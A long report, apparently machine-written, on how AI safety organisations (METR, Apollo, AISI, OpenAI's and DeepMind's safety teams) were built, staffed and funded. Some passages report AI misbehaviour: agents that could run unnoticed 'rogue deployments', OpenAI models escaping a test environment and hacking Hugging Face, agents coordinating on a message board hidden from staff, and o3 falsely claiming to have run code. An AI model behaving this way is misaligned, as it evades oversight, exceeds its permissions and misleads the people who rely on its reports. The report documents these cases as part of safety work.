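METR had been gathering these things since it became independent. Twelve days after leaving ARC, it offered to pay outsiders for task ideas and working tasks. In May 2024 it advertised for engineers to build tests of AI research ability, and by the end of that year it had published a comparison of AI agents and human experts on such work. The study would have been impossible without these steps.

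With more money, METR might have finished the study some months earlier, or even a year. METR could certainly buy some of the work, since contractors did most of the longer baselines. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the grant in October 2024, only five months before the study.

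METR also had to wait for other organisations to build enough AI models to show a trend. In an exploratory version, Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. When they dropped the two 2023 models, the doubling time fell to three months, so they could not trust a forecast based on either figure. They wrote the 66 very short tasks to include GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fail at anything longer than a minute. They could perhaps have used that idea to draw a rough version of the graph in 2023, but it would have had very few points and persuaded fewer people.

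METR's tasks also become less useful for measurement as models improve. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February acknowledges that models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and harder tasks, and found that models were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR also tried having AI models design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR still depends on experienced people to decide what is worth measuring.

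### METR's standing in 2026

Other organisations now use METR's work without being asked to. Epoch AI tracks METR's time-horizon measurement as one of its benchmarks (*METR Time Horizons*). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AISI has used a METR collection of AI misbehaviour to check how reliably monitoring systems catch it. At least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's software for running evaluations at large scale.

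The AI companies rely on METR more directly. Between March and early November 2026, METR announced eight assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring systems. Its most ambitious project, the Frontier Risk Report published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's researchers used the most capable internal models at each company, along with private information about how the company used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, they concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

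ARC Evals probably could not have written that report in 2023, even with the same access. The report required a large store of tests, several years of studying misbehaving agents, and four competitors willing to trust the same outside organisation with confidential information. In the same period, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information. It published two more pre-release evaluations that summer and autumn, one for OpenAI and one for Anthropic, so the companies apparently still trusted it.

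METR is still small for its influence. It lists 27 technical and six operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. AISI has more than three times as many technical staff.

### The cases side by side

Timaeus, a nonprofit that launched in October 2023, uses mathematics to study how a model's abilities develop during training. Four months after the launch, its researchers published a paper showing that small models learn in distinct stages. They built on a theory that co-founder Daniel Murfet was already working on at the University of Melbourne.

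Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT, founded Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems. It opened in October 2024 and released its first research the same day, so they had clearly done much of the work before the launch. In April 2025 it published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which often claimed to have run code that it had no means of running.

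The table gives the months from launch to each milestone and includes AISI for comparison. METR's figures count from mid-2022 and could be off by up to six months either way.

| Organisation | Launch | First full-time researchers | First public output | First access to an unreleased model | Repeated output | Survival of a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022, inside ARC | About 0 | 9 | 9 at the latest | About 27 | Left its host at 17 and changed director at 22, both by plan |
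| Apollo Research | May 2023 | 0 | 5 | 18 at the latest | Between 19 and 31 | Changed legal form at 32, by choice |
| AISI | June 2023 | 0 | 5 for demonstrations, 11 for a technical publication | 8 at the latest | 17 at the latest for tests, 20 for regular publications | Carried on after Sunak lost office at 13 |
| Timaeus | October 2023 | 0 | 4 | Not needed for its early work | Papers, mainly for other researchers | Some of its people left to found Resolution in 2026 |
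| Transluce | October 2024 | 0 | 0 | 6 at the latest | No clear date | No clear test |

The second column is nearly useless because all these organisations had researchers when they started. People seem to announce a research organisation once they have a team, so the column leaves out the time they took to find one.

The last column is weak for a different reason. METR and Apollo have handled large changes well, but they chose the changes and had months to prepare. AISI is the only organisation here that clearly lost its main backer against its will and kept operating. It is still partly a guess whether the nonprofits could survive suddenly losing a leader or funder.

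### When the clock really starts

New nonprofits seem to take less than a year to produce a first result and about two years to produce regular, trusted work. There are two reasons to doubt that these times reflect how long it takes to build an organisation.

METR began about a year before Apollo and AISI, yet all three became regular testers between 2024 and 2025. It seems more likely that demand arrived for all of them at once than that they happened to mature at the same time. Companies had just adopted policies that called for testing, and models had become capable enough for the results to be interesting. Apollo could not have found much scheming in the models of 2022, however well it was run. If so, the two years include a wait for demand that a founder starting now would avoid, though that founder would have to show companies something that METR, Apollo and AISI do not offer.

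Another explanation for Apollo's speed is the founders' earlier work. Three of its first eight members, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, had published interpretability research together in December 2022 at Conjecture, another London AI company. When Apollo launched, it was continuing an existing line of work and could already report promising early experiments. Hobbhahn had worked out his agenda during a training fellowship. On this view, the five months between launch and the summit demonstration were the end of a longer effort, which should be counted from 2022 at the latest.

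Prior experience seems to help most with the early milestones. Transluce, led by a Berkeley professor, was testing an unreleased OpenAI model within six months, while Apollo's younger founders took up to 18 months. ARC Evals had OpenAI's cooperation almost from the beginning because of who led it.

It is less clear that experience shortens the later part. AISI had 168 years of combined experience by its eighth month, far more than any nonprofit here had, and it still took 20 months to begin publishing regularly. Some of that delay probably comes from being part of government, since officials have to clear what AISI publishes and much of its work stays private. But METR's history supports the same doubt. Barnes and her advisers were well known in the field in 2022, and their team still had to write the tasks, pay people to attempt them and build the software.

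A proper test would need organisations whose founders had no research record, and none of these five qualifies. Until we have such cases, new founders should probably count from when their core team began doing research together, and treat Apollo's five months as the pace of a group with a head start.

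## What does a safety team inside an AI company have from the start, and what can it lose?

A safety team inside an AI company can skip much of the work that took the nonprofits two years. On its first day it has a payroll, lawyers, a computing cluster and colleagues who built the models it wants to study. But all of this belongs to the company, which can take it back. OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a promise of computing power and closed it ten months later. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has had a team doing similar work since 2016.

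### What the company provides

DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on preventing extreme harm from future AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) tell applicants they will have frontier models, a lot of computing power, and information about how Google produced the models. Outsiders rarely get that information. A tester with ordinary access may catch a model lying, but someone who can look up how Google trained it has a much better chance of finding out why.

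The team can also get help from Google's engineers, who handle everything down to the design of the chips. But tools built for huge products are slow and awkward for small experiments, so the team often does its early work on outside computers. Google's systems are worth using when an experiment is too big for a university to run.

A company can also pay more. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) offers $174,000 to $253,000 plus shares, while most staff at AISI can earn at most about $195,000.

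### What the team does not control

A safety team inside a company has only one funder, so it can't approach another if the company says no, as a nonprofit could. OpenAI reconsidered each team's computing budget every quarter.

Priorities are harder to judge from outside. DeepMind's researchers mostly choose their own projects, provided they can persuade Rohin Shah, who leads the team, and find enough collaborators. Yet the team has moved towards work on the company's products. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that they used to avoid the current priorities of Gemini, Google's main model, because such work took a lot of effort and seemed to teach them little about future risks. They now work closely with the Gemini teams because they think today's models are probably similar enough to the ones they worry about, which is a good reason but also one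 their employer would welcome.

A company team may also publish less than it finds. DeepMind has still not published most of its recent experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides, or most of its work on safeguards. The team says the safeguards work seldom leads to papers because it involves putting known methods into a product. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check unpublished work that may matter more than the papers.

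OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they later criticised it. After Vox exposed the terms in 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than humans (OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

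OpenAI then trained its models largely on people's judgements of their answers, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The team wanted to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to put it to work on the problem. To trust such a researcher, they would have to:

1. train it on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, with other AI systems helping to judge;
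2. search its behaviour and its inner workings for signs of trouble;
3. train some models to misbehave on purpose, and confirm that the checks caught them.

Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to a tweet by Leike cited in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The new team therefore started with experienced researchers, shared habits and access to unreleased models.

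Its first major paper came out in December 2023. Nobody could yet test whether humans can supervise a superhuman AI, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a much smaller model, including its mistakes. The resulting model generally did better than the smaller one, but worse than GPT-4 trained on correct answers. That month OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, with help from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

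The paper took five months, the same as Apollo's first result. It was more substantial research than Apollo's demonstration, but being inside a company did not obviously make the team faster.

By then the team had already lost one of its leaders. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that he played no part in directing the team after that. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Another of the team's projects, which broke GPT-4's inner workings down into recognisable concepts, came out in June, after the team was disbanded.

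Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. OpenAI also argued that it was bringing the researchers into its wider research instead of keeping them apart. Holmes takes this argument seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thinks critics had good reason to be sceptical.

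OpenAI has a point, because researchers who work with the people training a model can change it before it is finished. But moving 25 people to other teams wastes much of what their managers had learned about who worked well together.

Many of them left anyway. Leike went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Fortune (2024) lists eight more researchers who had left by that August, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, all three of whom had worked on the December paper. The list also includes John Schulman, the co-founder who led alignment work after Leike and who also went to Anthropic.

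### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. This was a smaller and much vaguer promise than giving the team a fifth of OpenAI's computers. The 20% was of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. It was also for the problem as a whole, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

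Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. It received a much smaller quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. One of these people said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

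Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to a 2026 New Yorker article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

The 1–2% and the 20% are percentages of different totals, so they don't show that the team got a tenth of its due or less. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and had 200 by the following spring (the doubling is invented for the example). The team would then have received 2 to 4 units. That is between a tenth and a fifth of its share if the promise meant 20 units every year, or between two-fifths and four-fifths if it meant 5 units a year.

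So on the reading most favourable to OpenAI, the shortfall could have been moderate. I doubt that reading, mainly because of another detail in the New Yorker account.

When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. That reply would be surprising if the company believed it was on schedule. OpenAI disputes a related claim that it saved its better hardware for work that made money. It did not answer Kahn's questions, and public data is not enough to determine how much it spent on the problem across all its teams.

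The promise did help OpenAI keep staff. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI got some of the benefit of the 20% without having to supply it.

### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since then.

| Team | Dates | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 at the end | Members moved to other teams |
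| AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | Not given | Closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | 7 | Members moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | October 2023 to July 2026, or still going | Not given | Work divided by type of risk |

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Mission Alignment as seven people whose job was to promote the company's mission. Some press accounts treat the team as the successor to Superalignment, which seems to overstate its role. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then left in July 2026.

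Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the same month. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. Critics replied that a team reporting to the head of research is less able to delay a release.

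OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both agree that separate leaders now handle cyber and biological risks, and OpenAI adds that these leaders report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. They disagree mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

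OpenAI's next actions are more informative than its organisation chart. That July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that committed it to pause at that point. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. The new safeguards increase the compute needed for parts of training by about 20%. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Altman said that OpenAI had moved a lot of compute to alignment research and monitoring.

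A written policy was still in force after the people who wrote it had moved on, which supports OpenAI's claim that safety work can survive without a separate team. Such a policy is organisational capital that does not depend on particular people. But OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that its staff did not know about, and we cannot tell whether a more stable safety staff would have noticed.

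### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. By August 2024 it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who counts as a member, so it must have started 2023 with roughly 16 to 26 and grown by about one person a month. AISI was adding two or three technical researchers a month in the same period with none of Google's advantages, so Google's resources do not seem to have determined how fast DeepMind's team grew.

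The team's explanation is that it was short of people. In early 2025 none of its projects was waiting for compute, and it guessed that a small percentage increase in staff would be worth about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in compute. The team wrote this in a recruitment post, where it had every reason to stress its need for people, but Superalignment's leaders could not have said that none of their projects was waiting for compute.

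Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team in 2024. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor, and the team was part of a larger safety organisation under Dragan. Two years later Shah was in charge. Shah and Farquhar give no headcount for 2026, but they list two years of steady output and more than 70 outside projects that team members advised. The team had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's inner workings into recognisable parts. It gave up most of that work after the method mostly failed on practical tasks, but the team continued.

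DeepMind, like OpenAI, has spread its safety work across more teams. Its safety team used to do much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on dangerous AI abilities and safeguards. Many teams across Google now share that work. But DeepMind's original team still exists, unlike OpenAI's, so dividing up the work is not in itself a sign of decline.

Anthropic is harder to compare, because dated headcounts are scarce for its alignment researchers and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. DeepMind's team estimated in early 2025 that Anthropic's safety staff was substantially larger than its own, that the two had published similar numbers of papers on AGI safety over the previous two years, and that OpenAI had published fewer. These are a rival's rough counts, and they don't measure quality. Anthropic has gained from OpenAI's troubles.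 Former OpenAI staff founded it after falling out with Altman, and Leike and Schulman joined them in 2024. Anthropic also loses people, such as Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired in February 2026 to run Preparedness.

### Why did some teams last?

One explanation is support from a company's leaders. DeepMind's founders cared about AGI safety in 2010, when doing so did not help their reputations, and one of them sponsored the team. Altman, by contrast, admitted in a New Yorker interview quoted by Tech Brew that he has little in common with much of traditional AI safety. Kahn's sources thought that Superalignment lost its only effective advocate for compute when it lost Sutskever.

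But Superalignment began with about as much senior support as a team can have. A co-founder led it, and the company publicly announced its budget. If support explains the outcome, it must be support that can survive a dispute among executives, and Superalignment's came largely from one man. Even that may not fully explain the outcome, since one of Kahn's sources said the compute problems began before the attempt to fire Altman.

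The other explanation is that a team lasts if it has enough experienced people to replace its leaders. DeepMind's safety team fits this well. Geoffrey Irving, who had led one of the two groups that became the present team, left for AISI around the end of 2023, and the team grew by more than a third over the following months. Its former members now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI.

OpenAI also had experienced people in 2024. Schulman was a co-founder and an obvious person to take over from Leike, but he left within three months. Experienced staff are useful as replacements only if they want to stay, and they can find other jobs most easily. Whether a team has good replacements therefore probably depends a good deal on how its staff feel about management, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

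Google also designs its own chips and makes enormous profits, while OpenAI was struggling to get enough chips to serve a sudden influx of ChatGPT users. Superalignment's plan needed vast computing power, so the team was bound to compete with OpenAI's products for it, whereas DeepMind's team preferred many modest projects. A less ambitious Superalignment team might have lasted longer under the same executives.

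Three companies are too few cases to choose between this many explanations. Management support looks more important than experienced staff, because losing it can drive those staff out, and because Superalignment's experienced staff could not get the team its chips. But that judgement rests mostly on accounts of one failure from people who were unhappy about it.

Better evidence may come soon. Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so its safety team now has to manage without one of the founders who had backed it from the beginning. At OpenAI, the chief executive says he is moving compute to alignment, but many of the company's senior safety staff have already left. If support from the top matters most, OpenAI's alignment research should recover within a year or so. If recovery takes much longer, the loss of staff probably mattered more.

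## Where do the researchers come from, and how long does hiring take?

Google DeepMind's safety team was short of people despite Google's money, and a new organisation has to recruit from the same small field. Hiring a researcher takes about three months from application to first day if it goes well. By then, many junior candidates have already spent three months to a year or more in a training fellowship funded by someone else. Experienced researchers are harder to recruit because most of them have good jobs and aren't looking at job adverts.

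### From application to useful work

Apollo Research's *We’re hiring* sets out a complete process:

1. Apollo reviews a CV and the answers to a few questions.
2. A 30-minute call covers the candidate's experience and motivation.
3. The candidate spends two to two and a half hours at home on a task close to the real job.
4. Apollo usually holds three one-hour interviews about the work.
5. The leadership holds a final one-hour interview.

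Apollo aims for new staff to start within three months of applying. The hiring stages take only about seven hours of the candidate's time, so most of the three months must go to waiting for replies, scheduling and notice periods.

Other employers publish how long individual hiring stages take. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process*, a 2024 Apollo Research job advert, and the careers pages of METR and its former host, ARC.

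| Stage | Employer | Stated time |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Epoch AI | Usually within two weeks of the closing date |
| First reply | Apollo, 2024 | Possibly several weeks |
| First to last interview | Apollo, 2024 | One month, as a target |
| Work test | Apollo | 2 to 2.5 hours |
| Trial | METR | About two days |
| Trial | ARC | About ten weeks, as a visiting researcher |
| Application to first day | Apollo | Three months, as a target |
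| First day to useful work | Apollo, 2024 | One to two weeks |

Employers wrote most of these figures for applicants, and nobody advertises their slowest hire, so a founder should allow some extra time.

METR's final trial used to last a few weeks, according to its 2024 advert *Research Assistant*. Somebody with a good job can take two days off for a trial, but would probably have to resign for one that lasts several weeks. The shorter trial therefore gives METR less information about each candidate but a better chance of attracting experienced ones.

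Employers have little control over notice periods and visas. Professionals in Britain commonly owe between one and three months' notice, which could use up Apollo's whole target. Apollo sponsors visas. In the United States, most companies have to enter an annual lottery for H-1B work visas, but some nonprofit research organisations are exempt and can apply at any time of year, which is one of the few ways a small charity can hire faster than OpenAI. METR (2026) told applicants for an engineering post that it could probably sponsor an exempt visa.

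### How Arcadia Impact chose its researchers

In 2026 Arcadia Impact, the London charity that hosts a new alignment team, needed seven researchers who could start at the same time. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours. They had to explain a gap in current AI safety research, how they would approach it, and how they would get the results to the people who needed them. Arcadia graded the proposals without knowing who had written them.

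Andrew Draganov, who led the hiring, found proposals and references the most informative parts of the process. He thinks he could have judged raw research ability about as well from those two alone. He used interviews mainly to see whether people would fit in. He shares the test only privately, because it would stop working if applicants could prepare for it over several months.

The test cost about $10,000, less than a month's pay for one researcher at the bottom of DeepMind's range, though reading the 50 proposals also took time. It is too early to know how well the test worked. The team was about four months old when Draganov gave his verdict, so he could not yet compare people's scores with their research.

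The training fellowship MATS (2026) analysed its own selection and found that a standard coding test predicted who got a place in three successive cohorts, but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated those fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that everything in the application together accounted for only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts.

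Coding tests may still be useful despite these results. Applicants with low scores mostly did not get in, so MATS could only compare people who had done fairly well, and small differences between good scores may mean little. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. MATS concludes that an application can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the best ones is largely guesswork. Arcadia's proposal is closer to the real work than a coding test, so it may do better.

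Employers rely heavily on references from people they trust. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders MATS interviewed at the end of 2025 preferred to have worked with a candidate themselves or to hear from a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because they thought every professor calls their students brilliant. MATS's selection data only partly supports this reliance on trusted references. Among references, those from AI safety organisations best predicted who got a place, but they only modestly predicted mentors' ratings, and most of that effect disappeared once MATS accounted for the rest of the application. Reviewers may simply have been impressed by names they recognised.

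### Finding people before there is a post

Arcadia could only test people who applied. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, starts from the assumption that the best person for a job probably won't apply, and its internal advice is to build a list of candidates long before a post opens:

- Everyone on the staff notes down impressive people they meet, read or hear on a podcast, and SaferAI keeps the names in a database.
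- Recruiters ask well-connected people for suggestions in a call, because few will stop to think about an email. They ask about a specific skill, such as choosing strategic questions, and avoid asking who is "best" in general.
- They ask the training fellowships for shortlists.
- If somebody turns a job down, SaferAI stays in touch and asks who else it should talk to.

Drawing on the experience of technology companies, the advice warns that a strong candidate may need three or four meetings before agreeing to apply, and that founders should expect to spend between a third and a half of their time on hiring. For an organisation with three founders, that equals at least one person working full-time. Draganov also networked a lot, and admits that he wasted much of his time on leads of varying usefulness.

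SaferAI finds candidates by asking for names, so it can only reach people whom somebody already knows. Arcadia's anonymous test doesn't have this limit, and is probably better for junior posts, which attract plenty of applicants. Asking for names is better for senior posts, because a research lead with a good job is unlikely to spend four hours on a proposal for a team they have barely heard of. SaferAI reports that asking for names has worked well, but doesn't say how many people it hired this way.

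### Fellowships as a long trial

A training fellowship lets an employer watch somebody work for months before offering them a job. MATS, one such fellowship, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. An AI model screened the applications and scored those that passed. Mentors then ranked the candidates who had applied to work with them. Each fellow does a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week.

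| Programme | Length | Size | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months | About 120 in summer 2026 | 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety |
| Astra | September 2026 to February 2027 | Not given | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| LASR Labs | 12 weeks in 2024 | Teams of four | Three people from the previous cohort at AISI and one at OpenAI |

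The MATS figures for length and outcome come from its call for winter 2027 applications and its *Autumn 2026*, and the Astra figures come from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. LASR Labs (2024) has each team write a paper under an experienced supervisor, and four of the five groups in the previous cohort had papers accepted at conferences or workshops. ARENA is a shorter course in AI engineering, so employers have less research from its participants to judge.

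Fellowships lead to jobs fairly directly. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* quotes Michael Chen, who worked with METR as a fellow and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt had a mentor from Redwood Research and now runs a team there. Constellation also offers fellows a placement service. MATS tells applicants that people mentored by Anthropic's researchers often find long-term jobs at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

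This route is slow for the fellow. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 programme closed on 6 September 2026. MATS sends offers in early to mid-November, and the programme runs from 19 January to 10 April. A fellow who goes straight into a job afterwards starts it seven months after the application deadline. More than 80% of those who apply for the extension get it, and for them the total is 13 to 20 months. The eventual employer pays for little of this, because MATS's donors cover a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and computing power.

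A new organisation can't hire from fellowships as easily as an established one, because most mentors work for established organisations and get to know the fellows first. Its best option is to have its own researchers act as mentors. Apollo offers no internships, but its staff regularly mentor on fellowships.

Some of the employers MATS interviewed said that even a three-month project often can't distinguish an independent researcher from somebody who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. The two groups may be hiring for different jobs, since four weeks is enough to see whether somebody can run experiments but not whether they can choose good ones.

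### What placement rates leave out

The placement rates in the table are encouraging but weaker evidence than they look. In May 2026, MATS (2026) reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety. The 75% it reported that August also covers people who finished during 2025 and have had less time to find work, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean MATS is doing worse.

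Survey results also depend on who replies and what counts as work. In a 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were doing research independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, and if none of the others were working on alignment, the true figure would be about 36% of all alumni. That is surely too low, but people who have left the field have less reason to reply. A later MATS review of its spring 2024 extension found 61% in full-time AI safety work within five months.

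Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses a larger sample, of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, and also suggests a rate of around 80%. But Clay could only include people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he warns that he produced the results quickly. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, several organisations give different placement figures in different places, while MATS and ARENA publish more modest figures and explain their limits.

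The bigger problem is that nobody has measured what the fellows would have done without MATS. The programme accepts about one applicant in 18, and those it accepts are talented and already keen to work in AI safety. If 75 of 100 fellows enter the field, but 60 of them would have done so anyway, the programme has added 15 researchers.

MATS could estimate the effect of its fellowship by following two groups for two years, the about 63 people it put on the waiting list for summer 2026 and the people ranked just above them who got in. MATS thinks that ranking the best applicants is mostly guesswork, so the two groups are probably similar enough for a fairly good comparison. It would still understate the effect of fellowships in general, because some people on the waiting list will get into another fellowship.

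One MATS alumnus, a founder of Timaeus, said in the 2024 MATS survey that Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed without the programme, but more than a year later. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what they had gained, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Most of these help people compete for jobs. A fellowship that mainly gives people a good reference may not add many researchers to the field, though it does help a new organisation choose between applicants.

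### Are good researchers scarce?

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn thought AI safety was turning away far too many good people. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* he wrote that the applicants in Apollo's unfinished hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He admitted he had no solid method, but guessed that there were two to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher added those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

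METR gave nearly the opposite account in late 2025. In an appeal for donations, it said the main constraint on its work was finding excellent new researchers and engineers. METR has to assess AI companies' arguments that their models are safe. These arguments increasingly depend on the details of how the companies trained the models, so METR wants to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies.

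Both can be right, because Hobbhahn's surplus was mostly people who needed some training, and METR wanted people who already had it. Later evidence supports this reading. The employers MATS interviewed had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them, so they hired only people who needed little help. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also found that employers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to complete research fellowships this year, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It adds that research managers, who help others do research but need not be great researchers themselves, are particularly hard to find.

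People still disagree about whether new organisations can turn junior researchers into senior ones. Hobbhahn argued that all senior people were junior once, and that many who could supervise were stuck in big companies with little reason to take on newcomers. He thought new organisations would give people somewhere to learn. The juniors of 2023 have now had three years to learn, and a few, such as Bhatt, do run teams. But employers were still complaining of a shortage at the end of 2025, so new research leads have not appeared fast enough to meet demand. It isn't clear whether this is because leading research takes longer to learn than Hobbhahn hoped, because the field grew so quickly, or because AI companies hired the people who had learned it.

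METR was asking for money, so it had some reason to stress a problem that money might solve. It said its recruiting depended partly on fundraising because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Money does seem to let organisations hire junior researchers within months, but with senior researchers it mostly moves people from one employer to another, which helps the organisation that gets them but doesn't reduce the shortage.

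Some large organisations had a different problem. They had the capacity to take on more staff, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

### Pay and slow offers

Apollo Research lost candidates to industry in its first year because it could not match the salaries they expected or make firm offers quickly enough. Both problems came from a shortage of funds, which its leaders also spent much of their time dealing with. An organisation that doesn't know whether it can pay somebody next year cannot promise them a job, so a better interview process would not have helped much. A founder who secures the money before recruiting can avoid at least this cause of delay.

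Employers have since raised their offers. METR now advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, but those companies also give their staff shares, which can be worth far more than the salary. Unlike a charity, Apollo has been able to offer its own shares since it became a company.

Pay seems to matter less to people at the start of their careers. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People with several years' experience and a family would probably answer differently, and new organisations find them the hardest to recruit.

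### What coding agents have changed

Employers now expect researchers to work with AI coding agents, which can write and run programs with little help. Apollo asks that all applicants use them fluently every day. ARC has begun taking expressions of interest from engineers who would automate its research. Arcadia's test required no programming, partly because Draganov thinks that writing a proposal is closer than programming to researchers' work, now that agents write much of the code.

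Employers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices when an agent has designed a program badly and tells it what to fix. Juniors more often accept the program, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organisations still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but a majority expected people who can invent new agendas to become more valuable within two years. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

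These forecasts are a year old, and agents have improved a lot since, so the change may come sooner. MATS had not formally checked how its similar forecasts from 2024 turned out. But if the employers are right, the shortage of senior people could get worse, because many researchers learn which experiments are worth running by first running them for somebody else.

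## How fast can a team grow before supervision runs short?

A dozen junior researchers need someone to tell them which experiments are worth running. Four research leads who can each supervise three newcomers can support a team of 16. Beyond that, the team can grow only as fast as its newcomers learn to lead or it can hire leads from elsewhere. Apollo Research more than doubled its staff in eight months and had new people contributing within a week or two. In the same period, it lost a lot of time to overly ambitious projects.

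### Why growing quickly costs more

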